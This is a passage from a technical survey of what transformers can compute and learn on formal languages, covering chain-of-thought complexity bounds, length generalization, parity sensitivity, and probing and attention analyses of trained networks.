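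The parallel shortcut that Liu and colleagues described, which merges neighbouring tables in pairs, works for the cups. But the number of rounds of merging grows with the logarithm of the input length, so a network with a fixed number of layers can only use the shortcut up to some maximum length.

### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought lifts the limit on sequential steps, because the model processes each token it has written before it writes the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps at different chain lengths.

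A transformer can simulate a finite automaton by writing one token for each input symbol, plus one for the answer. The token for each symbol records the automaton's state after reading it. For parity and the string 1101, the chain would be "odd, even, even, odd". Each new state depends only on the last state written and the next input symbol, which attention can look up by position. The same method solves the problem of the five cups.

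A Turing machine is harder to simulate because it can overwrite its memory, whereas a transformer cannot change tokens it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having each token record the machine's new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To read the machine's current memory cell, the transformer adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position, then looks up the most recent token that records a write there. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens.

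They also proved a result in the opposite direction. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more in roughly n² + t² operations, because each token can draw on all the earlier ones. So a short chain cannot replace an arbitrarily long computation. Together with later work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, this gives the following picture:

| Length of the chain | What transformers can recognise |
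|---|---|
| No chain | Only languages in TC0 |
| Logarithmic in the input length | Still only languages in TC0 |
| Linear | All regular languages, and none beyond the context-sensitive ones |
| Polynomial | Exactly the languages in P |

The constructions assume logarithmic precision, attention that divides its weight equally among the top-scoring positions, and a slightly more flexible layer normalisation than usual. Under different assumptions, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that polynomially long chains let transformers solve any problem in P/poly, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. This class is larger than P because each input length can have its own circuit, even if no single program could produce them all.

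Petty and colleagues misreport Merrill and Sabharwal's result when they cite it for the claim that transformers with linearly many chain-of-thought steps are in NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that these transformers can simulate finite automata, which is an NC1-complete problem. This sets a lower bound on the transformers' power. The upper bound they give is roughly quadratic time and linear memory.

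NC1 is almost certainly too low an upper bound for a linear chain of thought. A linear chain can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine linear time. Adding enough blanks to the input turns any problem in P into a linear-time problem, because running time is measured relative to input length. So if linear chains could recognise only languages in NC1, all of P would be in NC1, which hardly any theorist believes. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether a linear chain can recognise every context-free language. That would require an algorithm that recognises them all in roughly quadratic time, and nobody has found one.

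### Parsing in parallel

A model could also get more sequential steps without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly. Jerad and colleagues asked how many repetitions, or loops, a transformer would need to recognise any context-free language. They also let it use padding, blank symbols after the input that provide extra positions for storing intermediate results.

Their method works with items, which are possible entries in a CKY chart. For aabb, one item is "S generates the substring from 1 to 3". To prove an item, one can split its substring in two and prove an item for each part.

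Parsing a string from the top down can be slow. With the five-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ, the only useful first split of a string of 32 a's and 32 b's separates one a from the other 63 letters. The next separates one b from the remaining 62, and so on. The parse tree is so lopsided that working down it takes more than 60 rounds, even with unlimited parallel processing.

Jerad and colleagues avoid this with slashed items, which describe part of a parse tree with a hole in it. For the string aabb, the slashed item "S from 0 to 4, with S from 1 to 3 taken out" represents the claim that S can generate an a, then an S, then a b. This is true because S ⇒ A C ⇒ a C ⇒ a S B ⇒ a S b. If S also generates the ab that fills the hole, then S generates all of aabb.

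A parse tree can now be cut anywhere, including in the middle. Camille Jordan showed in 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most about half the original size. In the 64-letter example, a good place to cut is the S that covers the middle 32 letters. This splits the tree's 127 nonterminals into an inner piece with 63 and an outer piece with 64. Cutting the pieces repeatedly in the same way takes 14 rounds plus a small constant.

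The right place to cut isn't given in advance, so the transformer tries every possibility at once and accepts if any of them works. This takes a lot of computation. A slashed item has four endpoints, so a string of length N has on the order of N⁴ such items. Each can be cut next in about N² places, which brings the total to about N⁶.

Recognition needs much less padding when the language is unambiguous, meaning that it has a grammar that gives each string at most one parse tree. The method works upwards from single letters and keeps a list of proven items. In each round, it links an unproven item to a smaller one if the smaller one and an item already on the list would together prove the larger one. It then follows these links in search of proven items. Because the grammar is unambiguous, there is never more than one path between two items, so the links from any item form a tree, which the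 network can evaluate in about log N loops. The procedure takes about log N rounds, so about log² N loops in total, and it needs padding only for the possible links, of which there are about N³.

| Languages | Loops | Padding symbols | Padding for 50 letters, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | log N | N⁶ | 15,625,000,000 |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | 125,000 |
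| Unambiguous and linear (at most one nonterminal on the right of each rule) | log N | N² | 2,500 |

These figures also assume that some attention heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The heads in a text-generating model attend only to earlier positions, and the proofs require another factor of N for such heads.

Jerad and colleagues then trained small transformers on six tasks, with and without these resources. The scores are the best of five training runs, in per cent:

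| Language | Fixed depth | With log N loops | With log N loops and padding proportional to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| One type of bracket | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Two types of bracket | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True Boolean formulas, ordinary notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True Boolean formulas, postfix notation | 67 | 75 | 75 |

Jerad and colleagues highlight gains of 4 to 8 points on the harder languages. The largest, 8 points, is for formulas in postfix notation, where the operator comes after the values it combines ("1 0 OR"). This fits the theory well, because they had proved that log N loops without padding are enough for that language, and that a fixed number of layers is not enough unless TC0 equals NC1. But formulas in ordinary notation gained only 1 point, and aⁿbⁿ, which should be easy for all three designs, gained up to 4. Only the best of five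 runs is reported, so small differences may be noise. The experiment also used far less padding than the general theorems require, so it doesn't really test them.

### When the grammar is part of the input

In all of Jerad and colleagues' results, the grammar is fixed in advance. In *RELIC*, the same weights have to work for every grammar.

Recognition is harder when the grammar is part of the input, and how much harder depends on whether a rule can produce the empty string. Strobl et al. and Merrill and Sabharwal describe this problem as P-complete. Petty et al. place it in AC1, but only for grammars without empty-string rules. Both are right, because empty-string rules allow a grammar to encode a circuit. For a gate G that needs both B and C to be true, the grammar has the rule G → B C. For a gate that needs only one of them, it has G → B and G → C. Each true input gets a rule that replaces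 it with the empty string, and each false input gets no rule. The grammar then generates the empty string exactly when the circuit outputs "true", so recognising even the empty string can be as hard as evaluating the circuit.

If a grammar has no rules that erase nonterminals, every nonterminal must produce at least one letter. In Chomsky normal form, a string of ℓ letters then has a parse tree with exactly 2ℓ − 1 nonterminals, and balanced cutting keeps the number of rounds small. Erasing rules can make the tree enormous. For example, if twenty rules each turn one nonterminal into two copies of the next, and one more rule erases the last nonterminal, the parse tree for the empty string has over a million leaves.

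For a fixed grammar, empty-string rules hardly matter, since one can remove them once and build the result into the weights. When the grammar is in the prompt, the model would have to remove them itself. The grammars in *RELIC* have no empty-string rules, which puts the task in AC1. The task is still NC1-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NC1, so a transformer that answers immediately cannot get every case right unless TC0 equals NC1. A transformer can get every case right if it first generates a polynomially long chain of thought.

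### How long the chain has to be

Petty and colleagues state that the number of steps a chain needs for their task grows at least as fast as G·ℓ^1.7 and no faster than G·ℓ^6, written Ω(G·ℓ^1.7) and O(G·ℓ^6), where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. They derive these bounds from the running time of standard parsing algorithms, which is proportional to G·ℓ³, using Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems to convert running time into chain length.

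The upper end comes from simulating a parser. The figure of G·ℓ³ is for a computer that can access any memory cell directly, whereas the Turing machine in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction moves along its tape one cell at a time. Converting from one to the other can square the running time, as it does in their example of searching a graph. Squaring would give G²·ℓ^6 here, but a machine that keeps its rules in sorted order and rescans the chart at each split stays within G·ℓ^6, apart from logarithmic factors.

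The lower end relies on the opposite theorem, that a computer can simulate a chain of t tokens in roughly t² operations, plus the square of the prompt's length. So if recognition takes time T, and T is much larger than the square of the prompt's length, the chain needs at least about √T tokens. The square root appears because a transformer does more work per token as its text grows, so it doesn't have to write out every rule check. For T = G·ℓ³, this gives a minimum of about √G·ℓ^1.5 tokens.

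That is lower than the stated G·ℓ^1.7. This theorem would give the stated figure only if recognition took time G²·ℓ^3.4, which is more than CKY needs. The exponent 1.7 may have come from taking the square root of 3, but the square root of ℓ³ is ℓ^1.5.

Even the ℓ^1.5 minimum holds only if recognition takes at least cubic time, and Valiant's method is already faster. Its exponent is below 2.38, which lowers the minimum to about ℓ^1.19. Lee's theorem shows why cubic time is hard to beat in practice, but does not prove that it is the minimum. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the best known lower bounds for context-free parsing are below quadratic, which is too low for their theorem to imply anything about chain length.

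Here is what the formulas give for 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, if every constant factor is 1:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| √G·ℓ^1.5, the minimum if parsing takes cubic time | about 7,900 |
| G·ℓ^1.7, the stated minimum | about 390,000 |
| Rule checks in CKY | about 10.4 million |
| G·ℓ^6, the stated maximum | about 7.8 trillion |

The constants are unknown, so none of these predicts how many tokens a model should write, but they do show how wide the range is. The theory gives much stronger support to the claim that a method that works for every grammar and string should need longer chains as the problems grow.

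The bounds also describe the worst case. A derivation of a 50-letter string in Chomsky normal form has 99 steps, and a model that happened to try the right rules first could write it down and correctly answer yes. If a string contains a symbol that no rule produces, a model can validly reject it in one sentence. A short chain of thought on a single problem can therefore come from sound reasoning, which makes it harder to infer a model's strategy from token counts.

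### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Limits on expressivity apply to every transformer of the kind studied, however it was trained. Positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

In Jerad and colleagues' experiments, expressivity was a poor guide to which languages the trained networks did well on. The fixed-depth transformer scored only 90% on aⁿbⁿ and 68% on palindromes, although theorists have described fixed-depth transformers that recognise each of these languages perfectly. It scored 80% on true formulas in ordinary notation, although no fixed-depth transformer can recognise that language at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

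Parity is the clearest case of a language that transformers can recognise in principle but may not learn in training. Chiang and Cholak built a network by hand that recognises it with only two layers and nine numbers per position, but the transformers they trained on the same task did not learn it.

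## What transformers learn when trained on one formal language

To find out which rules transformers learn in training, researchers usually train a small one on short strings from one language and test it on longer ones. An exact rule works at any length, so a network that has learned it should stay accurate. If accuracy falls, researchers usually conclude that the network learned something that works only at the training lengths. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) describe the common view that success on longer strings is a sign of an underlying algorithm rather than length-dependent heuristics.

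Testing a model on new strings of the same length as its training strings would reveal less than testing it on longer ones. The 52-state automaton for aⁿbⁿ described earlier would classify strings of up to 50 letters correctly and fail only on longer ones.

### Counting and repetition

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) ran this kind of test on 27 languages in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. For most languages, they used 10,000 training strings of 1 to 50 symbols. The transformers were tiny, with at most four layers. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, updating a memory with each symbol.

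The networks received only strings in the language, and after each symbol they had to predict every symbol that could legally come next. In aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aa can continue with a or b, but aab can continue only with b. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right, so guessing scores close to zero. A network that predicts perfectly can also determine whether a string belongs to the language, by rejecting it at the first illegal symbol and checking at the end whether it may stop there.

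Transformers usually get information about word order from position encodings, which are numbers that mark where each symbol stands. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried absolute encodings (the position itself), relative encodings (the distance between two symbols) and none at all. Without encodings, the only clue to order is that each position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. These are the percentages of aⁿbⁿcⁿ strings that each network got right:

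| Network | Length 1–50 | Length 51–100 | Length 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute encodings | 100 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, relative encodings | 100 | 31.3 | 22.0 |
| Transformer, no encodings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |

An experimenter who tried only absolute positional encodings could easily have concluded that transformers can't learn to compare three counts. Results were similar for two other kinds of counting language, where the transformers without positional encodings scored 93.0% and 99.8% on the longest strings.

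The transformers did much worse on some regular languages, although these are lower in the Chomsky hierarchy. The LSTMs scored 100% on all the languages below, at both lengths:

| Language | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| (ab)\*: ab repeated any number of times | 100 | 100 |
| (aa)\*: an even number of a's | 100 | 0 |
| (abab)\*: abab repeated any number of times | 100 | 5.4 |
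| Parity: an even number of 1s | 68.7 | 0 |
| D₂: a's and b's as brackets, nested at most two deep | 74.6 | 3.1 |

When Bhattamishra and colleagues let a network learn its own position encodings for (aa)\*, the encodings came to alternate between two values, which is what the language requires. The network still scored 0% on longer strings, because it had no trained encodings for the extra positions. When the researchers supplied an encoding that alternates forever, it scored 100% on both the shorter and longer strings. That encoding did not help with (aaaa)\*, which repeats every four symbols.

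### Tasks from across the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They reported the best of ten training runs because they wanted to know whether a type of network could learn the right algorithm at all.

Most of these tasks were not membership tests. The networks had to turn one string into another, for example by reversing it. Delétang and colleagues avoided recognition because there is no general way to choose a finite set of negative examples that is sufficient for learning a language. Some of the scores, in per cent of output symbols:

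| Task | Level | Guessing | Transformer | LSTM | Recurrent network with a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Regular | 50 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Sort the symbols | Context-sensitive | 20 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 |

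Adding a stack helped with reversal, as the Chomsky hierarchy predicts. But the hierarchy is a poor guide to how transformers perform, since they did well at sorting and scored close to chance on parity.

In the even pairs task, a model must decide whether the number of switches between a and b in a string is even. The number is even exactly when the first and last symbols match, so a model can solve the task by comparing those two symbols, even though the task looks like parity. A high score therefore doesn't show that a transformer learned to count switches.

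Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings caused many of the failures. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, first-layer activity looked much the same on strings of length 40 and 50, but was completely different at length 150.

### Why parity is hard to learn

The transformers in the 2020 experiments did badly on parity even at the training lengths, so unfamiliar positions can't be the whole explanation. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to how often changing one symbol changes the answer.

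Take the string 10110, which has three 1s. Here is what happens to three yes-or-no questions when one symbol changes:

| String | Is the number of 1s even? | Are most symbols 1s? | Is the first symbol a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10110** | no | yes | yes |
| 00110 | yes | no | no |
| 11110 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10010 | yes | no | yes |
| 10100 | yes | no | yes |
| 10111 | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes that alter the answer | 5 | 3 | 1 |

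The last row gives the sensitivity of each question at this string. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length. For the 32 strings of length five, the average is 5 for parity, 1.875 for the majority question and 1 for the first symbol. At length 100, the averages are 100, about 8 and 1.

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long strings, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must sit at a very narrow minimum of the error, where almost any small change to its weights ruins its answers. Suppose the network outputs 1 for strings with an even number of 1s and −1 for strings with an odd number. If a wide network's weights are changed randomly, by however little, the average squared change in its output approaches 1 as strings get longer. A network that answered 0 for every string, halfway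 between the two answers, would have the same average squared error.

The explanation builds on Hahn's earlier result that one symbol in an input of length n can have only a tiny effect on the output unless layer normalisation magnifies it. Parity needs a lot of magnification, which small changes to the weights disturb.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions of a string: parity, majority, the first symbol and the average of the symbols. They used strings of length 4 to 30, with ten runs for each function and length, and kept only the runs that learned the function. For parity, the loss minima that training reached got steadily narrower as strings got longer. For the other three functions, the minima were far wider and changed little with length.

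They also found that transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when the training data leaves the answer open. They assigned random yes-or-no answers to all 1,024 binary strings of length ten and trained on 128, 256 or 512 of them. Across all the strings, the networks' answers formed a less sensitive function than the assigned answers did. The same bias could favour a heuristic that depends on a few symbols over a rule that depends on all of them.

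A chain of thought that tracks parity symbol by symbol removes this obstacle, because each step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, and the dips in its loss landscape stayed wide even for strings of about 300 symbols.

The theorem applies only as string length approaches infinity, and only to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes where the weights that perform well are, but doesn't prove that training will fail to find them.

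### Which rules carry over to longer strings

Sensitivity doesn't explain the failure on D₂ or predict which other languages will be difficult. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general test, based on a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition; add, subtract and compare counts; and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For aⁿbⁿ, it can perform the two checks from the earlier example by testing that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that the number of a's with an earlier b is zero.

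Huang and colleagues studied an idealised learner that perfectly fits every string up to half its maximum length and is biased toward simple networks. They proved that if the language has a C-RASP program and the training strings are long enough, the learner gets every string right up to the full length. For transformers with position encodings, the programs can also refer to nearby symbols or to repeating patterns of positions, which is enough to recognise (aa)\*.

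Parity has no C-RASP program, even with these additions. A program can count the 1s, but it can make only a fixed number of comparisons, so it cannot check the total against every even number. C-RASP also has no program that recognizes the strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. An automaton can recognize them easily by storing only the latest a or b.

Huang and colleagues then retested 17 regular languages from the 2020 experiments. They found programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols did well on strings of 101 to 150 symbols in the 13 languages with programs, but failed in the other four.

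A program can recognise D₂ by checking that the running count of a's minus b's stays between 0 and 2 and ends at 0. A transformer without position encodings can tell positions apart if the input has a start symbol, because evenly spread attention gives that symbol a half, then a third, then a quarter of the total as the string goes on. Bhattamishra and colleagues had argued that such transformers cannot recognise D₂ because they process every a in a run of a's identically, but that argument assumes the input has no start symbol.

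*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. For example, the language of all strings made by joining blocks of ab and bbaa has a C-RASP program, but replacing bbaa with aabb gives a language that has none.

A running total of a's minus b's shows why. In the first language, ab takes the total to 1 and back, while bbaa takes it down to −2 and back. Every step from 0 to −1 must therefore come with exactly one step from −1 to −2, and a program can check that the two counts match whenever the total returns to 0. In the second language, both blocks take the total above 0. The valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb each have two steps from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 2, so these counts can't distinguish them. Yang and colleagues' theorem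 implies that no C-RASP program can separate all valid strings from all invalid ones.

One study tested transformers on 125 regular languages, training them on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had to track the state of each language's automaton. On languages with C-RASP programs, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. On the other languages, it usually collapsed once strings were slightly longer than those in training.

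These results come from selected networks. For each language, Yang and colleagues took the network sizes and training settings that gave perfect scores on short strings and chose the combination that worked best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five networks that were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best. The successes therefore show that training can find a rule that also works on longer strings, but not how often it does. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best networks failed.

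### What failure on longer strings shows

Untrained position encodings explain some of the failures. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each training string started at a random place in a longer window, so the encodings for late positions were also trained. Transformers then succeeded on (aa)\*, where they had scored 0% in 2020. But Yang, Veseli and colleagues used no position encodings, and their networks still failed on languages without C-RASP programs, so untrained encodings cannot explain those failures.

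The training strings may also be too short to identify the rule. A network that learned the 52-state automaton's language instead of aⁿbⁿ would fit every string of up to 50 letters perfectly. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can use the size of a C-RASP program to compute how long the training strings must be to guarantee that a learner finds the right program. This is because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, they proved a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the program.

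In one cited experiment, networks trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million or 3 billion parameters, but those trained on 30 digits generalised to 60.

Henry and colleagues calculated how quickly random strings can become informative as they get longer. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and it takes strings of 20 letters to show everything the rule does. In the worst case their bound allows, only about one in a million random 20-letter strings is informative, but more than half of random 40-letter strings are. A few long training strings can therefore be more useful than a huge number of short ones.

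The lack of a computable bound also makes the C-RASP theory harder to test. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive account so far, but points out that it leads to paradoxes. For example, parity restricted to strings with at most a million 1s has a C-RASP program, which compares the count with every even number up to a million. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings if the training strings are long enough, but those might have to be far longer than anyone could use.

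LSTMs trained on the same languages and string lengths did generalise, so short strings do not fully explain the transformers' 2020 failures. The data was enough for a network that tends to learn automata. The transformers therefore failed both because several rules fit the data and because of which of those rules transformers tend to learn.

A transformer that fails on long strings may still have learned something very close to the right rule. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that a transformer with slightly inaccurate weights for parity will fail on long enough strings, even if the exact weights would work at every length. Such a failure results from small errors in the weights rather than from a surface heuristic.

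In experiments by Yang, Veseli and colleagues, the networks that failed on longer strings had scored 100% on held-out strings of the training lengths. A crude check, such as looking at the first and last symbols, would not score 100% on most of these languages. The failures are good evidence that the networks' procedures depended on length, but those procedures could have been exact for strings of up to about 50 symbols, like the parallel shortcuts that Liu and colleagues described.

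Success on longer strings is not conclusive either, because a heuristic may make no more mistakes on them than on shorter ones. For example, accepting any string with no b before an a was a more accurate check for aⁿbⁿ at length 20 than at length 4. Predicting every legal next symbol is a much stricter test, since a network using this check could not predict when the b's must stop.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

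The experiments described so far trained small networks from scratch. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 18 open language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, all pretrained on ordinary text. They taught each model a context-free language both by fine-tuning, which updated its weights using example strings, and by in-context learning, which put the examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The models were given no grammar or instructions.

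The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a string, rather than asking the model whether the string belonged to the language. To make invalid strings, they added, deleted or replaced one symbol in a valid string and used a parser to confirm that the result was outside the language. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

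The comparison with invalid strings matters because training also made nearby invalid strings more probable. A model that assigns increasing probability to valid strings may have learned only roughly what they look like.

With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more, with model-family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen with up to 32 examples. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning was better for most models, though in-context learning came close for Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

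Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on languages made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar, without teaching them the new rules. The two methods did about equally well, and both worked well only on the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning therefore had an advantage only on the language the model had learned.

Even a score above 0.99 doesn't show that a model learned the whole grammar. In one grammar, every string is a sequence of the runs 31, 123, 65, 645, 987 and 87. Changing the 1 in 31 to a 5 produces the pair 35, which never occurs in a valid string. A model could spot many invalid strings by learning which digits can stand next to each other, without learning the larger rules for arranging the runs.

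In-context learning also depended heavily on which symbols the language used. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the digits with tokens that were very rare in the model's original training data, in-context learning performed worst, while fine-tuning performance changed much less. This is evidence that in-context learning relied partly on the model's familiarity with the symbols, but it doesn't show whether the model had been using a heuristic or had trouble applying a sound method to unfamiliar tokens.

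## What the internals of trained models show

The two exact checks for aⁿbⁿ described earlier (equal numbers of a's and b's, and no b before an a) give the same answer as a parser for every non-empty string, so no test string can show which method a network uses. Its internal activity might, because the methods need different intermediate results. The checks need two totals, while a parser has to work out which substrings each nonterminal can generate.

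Probing means training a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict some fact about the input from the numbers inside a network. Attention analysis means measuring how much weight each position gives to the others. A causal intervention means changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on its output.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a common intervention called activation patching. Researchers run a network on an input it gets right and on an altered version it gets wrong, then copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, that component carried information the network needed. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns, citing earlier work, that the results can depend heavily on the choice of inputs and measure, and that a successful patch shows that a component contributes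 in one setup but does not explain the whole algorithm.

### An automaton without its sequence of states

The parallel shortcut that Liu and colleagues described gives each symbol a table of next states and merges neighbouring tables. For the automaton that recognises "any number of a's, then any number of b's", with states 1 (only a's so far), 2 (reading b's) and 3 (rejecting), the tables are:

| Substring | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
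|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ab | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| abab | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton starts in state 1, so abab takes it to state 3 and it rejects the string. Reading letter by letter, it would pass through states 1, 2, 3 and 3. The merging method works out both halves at the same time, so it has a table for the second ab before working out which state the automaton would be in at that point. A researcher who probed a middle layer for the current state might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network was not following the automaton.

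Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The networks read strings of 100 symbols and had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. The best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new strings for every finite automaton they tried, including the five-cups problem. Merging 100 symbols takes only seven rounds, so the theoretical limit on fixed-depth networks is no obstacle at this length. More complicated automata needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

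These scores don't show which shortcut a network learned, but Liu and colleagues found some internal evidence for one automaton. In this automaton, a marker moves left or right along a row of squares and stays put if a move would take it past either end. Nothing has blocked the marker since it last touched an end, so its position is that end plus the net number of steps since. Their hand-built solution uses attention to find the last contact with each end, and some attention heads in a trained network concentrated on exactly those points in the input. However, they managed to interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that their trained networks generally match their proofs.

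The learned versions became less accurate when the inputs changed. Networks trained on parity made mistakes on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings, and training on shifted positions only partly helped. But when Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state, with attention biased towards recent tokens, the models remained perfectly accurate.

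### Decoding a parse tree

Context-free grammars give researchers more structure to look for. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars with seven levels of symbols, where each symbol expands into two or three from the level below. The hardest grammar has only three symbols on each level under the root, and half its strings are longer than 247 letters. Many short substrings could come from several higher-level symbols, and only the wider context determines which one is correct. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next letter, without showing them any grammar rules or parse trees.

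They then trained a linear probe to work out, for each letter, which nonterminal it came from at each level. These are the percentages it got right for the hardest grammar, from the level just above the letters to the level just below the root:

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with rotary (relative) position encodings | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
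| Network with fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network is a useful baseline because a probe can pick up patterns in the string by itself. At level 2, a probe on the untrained network already gets 68.6% right, so the standard network's 85.9% is only about 17 points better. At level 4 the gap is about 50 points, which is strong evidence that training put information about the tree into the network.

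Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the information about a nonterminal sits at or next to the last letter of the substring it generates. The CKY chart for aabb shows why this location is useful. The C that covers abb combines an S that ends at the third letter with a B that ends at the fourth. A network that stores each result where its substring ends must therefore retrieve the S from the third letter when it processes the fourth. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that positions where nonterminals end tend to attend to the nearest earlier ends.

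They compare this to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones, as CKY does. The resemblance is partial, because the probe recovers the nonterminals in the correct tree, while CKY also records those that don't become part of a complete parse, such as the two S's in its chart for abab. A recogniser needs to handle these too, but the main experiments trained networks only on valid strings.

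The network in the third row of the table is a bigger problem for the comparison. It is somewhat wider than the others and averages over earlier letters with weights that never depend on the string, so it cannot direct its attention to the ends of nonterminals. The probe still did at least as well on this network as on the standard one, and the network also generated valid strings more reliably. Networks with relative position encodings did best on the harder grammars, so flexible attention seems to help, but decoding the tree doesn't require the attention pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li compare to dynamic programming.

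They did not test that pattern by disrupting it, and they present their results as evidence that the networks "largely mimic" dynamic programming, without identifying a specific version. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) later stated the conclusion more strongly in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, citing the study as showing that transformers approximately implement a standard parsing algorithm.

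### Nested brackets without a visible stack

The textbook method for checking nested brackets uses a stack. In the matching attention pattern, each position attends to the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, looked for this pattern in small two-layer transformers they had trained on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. Most of the networks' attention patterns did not look like a stack, even though all the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training.

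The attention patterns also changed with the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks of the same design and measured the squared differences between their attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns made of random numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li ran each training experiment only once, so they could not measure this variation.

A network can even track nested brackets without selective attention. In one such design, the first layer labels every bracket with its type and depth, and the second averages over the whole string. If the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel, the average depends only on the unmatched brackets. In "([]", the square brackets cancel and leave "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets are left, their depth labels show which one is innermost. Wen and colleagues proved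 that this works for strings of any length under any fixed limit on depth, and networks they trained with uniform attention scored above 99%.

An attention map that doesn't resemble a stack is no evidence that a network ignores nesting. A map that does resemble one doesn't prove that the network tracks nesting, since later parts of the network may make little use of what the attention collects. Inspecting a single weight matrix is also inconclusive, because Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can share any one chosen matrix and still behave differently.

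Their networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not learned a fully general method. Networks in which matched pairs cancelled more completely tended to do better on long strings. When the researchers added a training penalty for changing the output after a block of matched brackets, both cancellation and accuracy on long strings improved. Cancellation depends on several parts of the network working together, so nobody could detect it from a single attention map.

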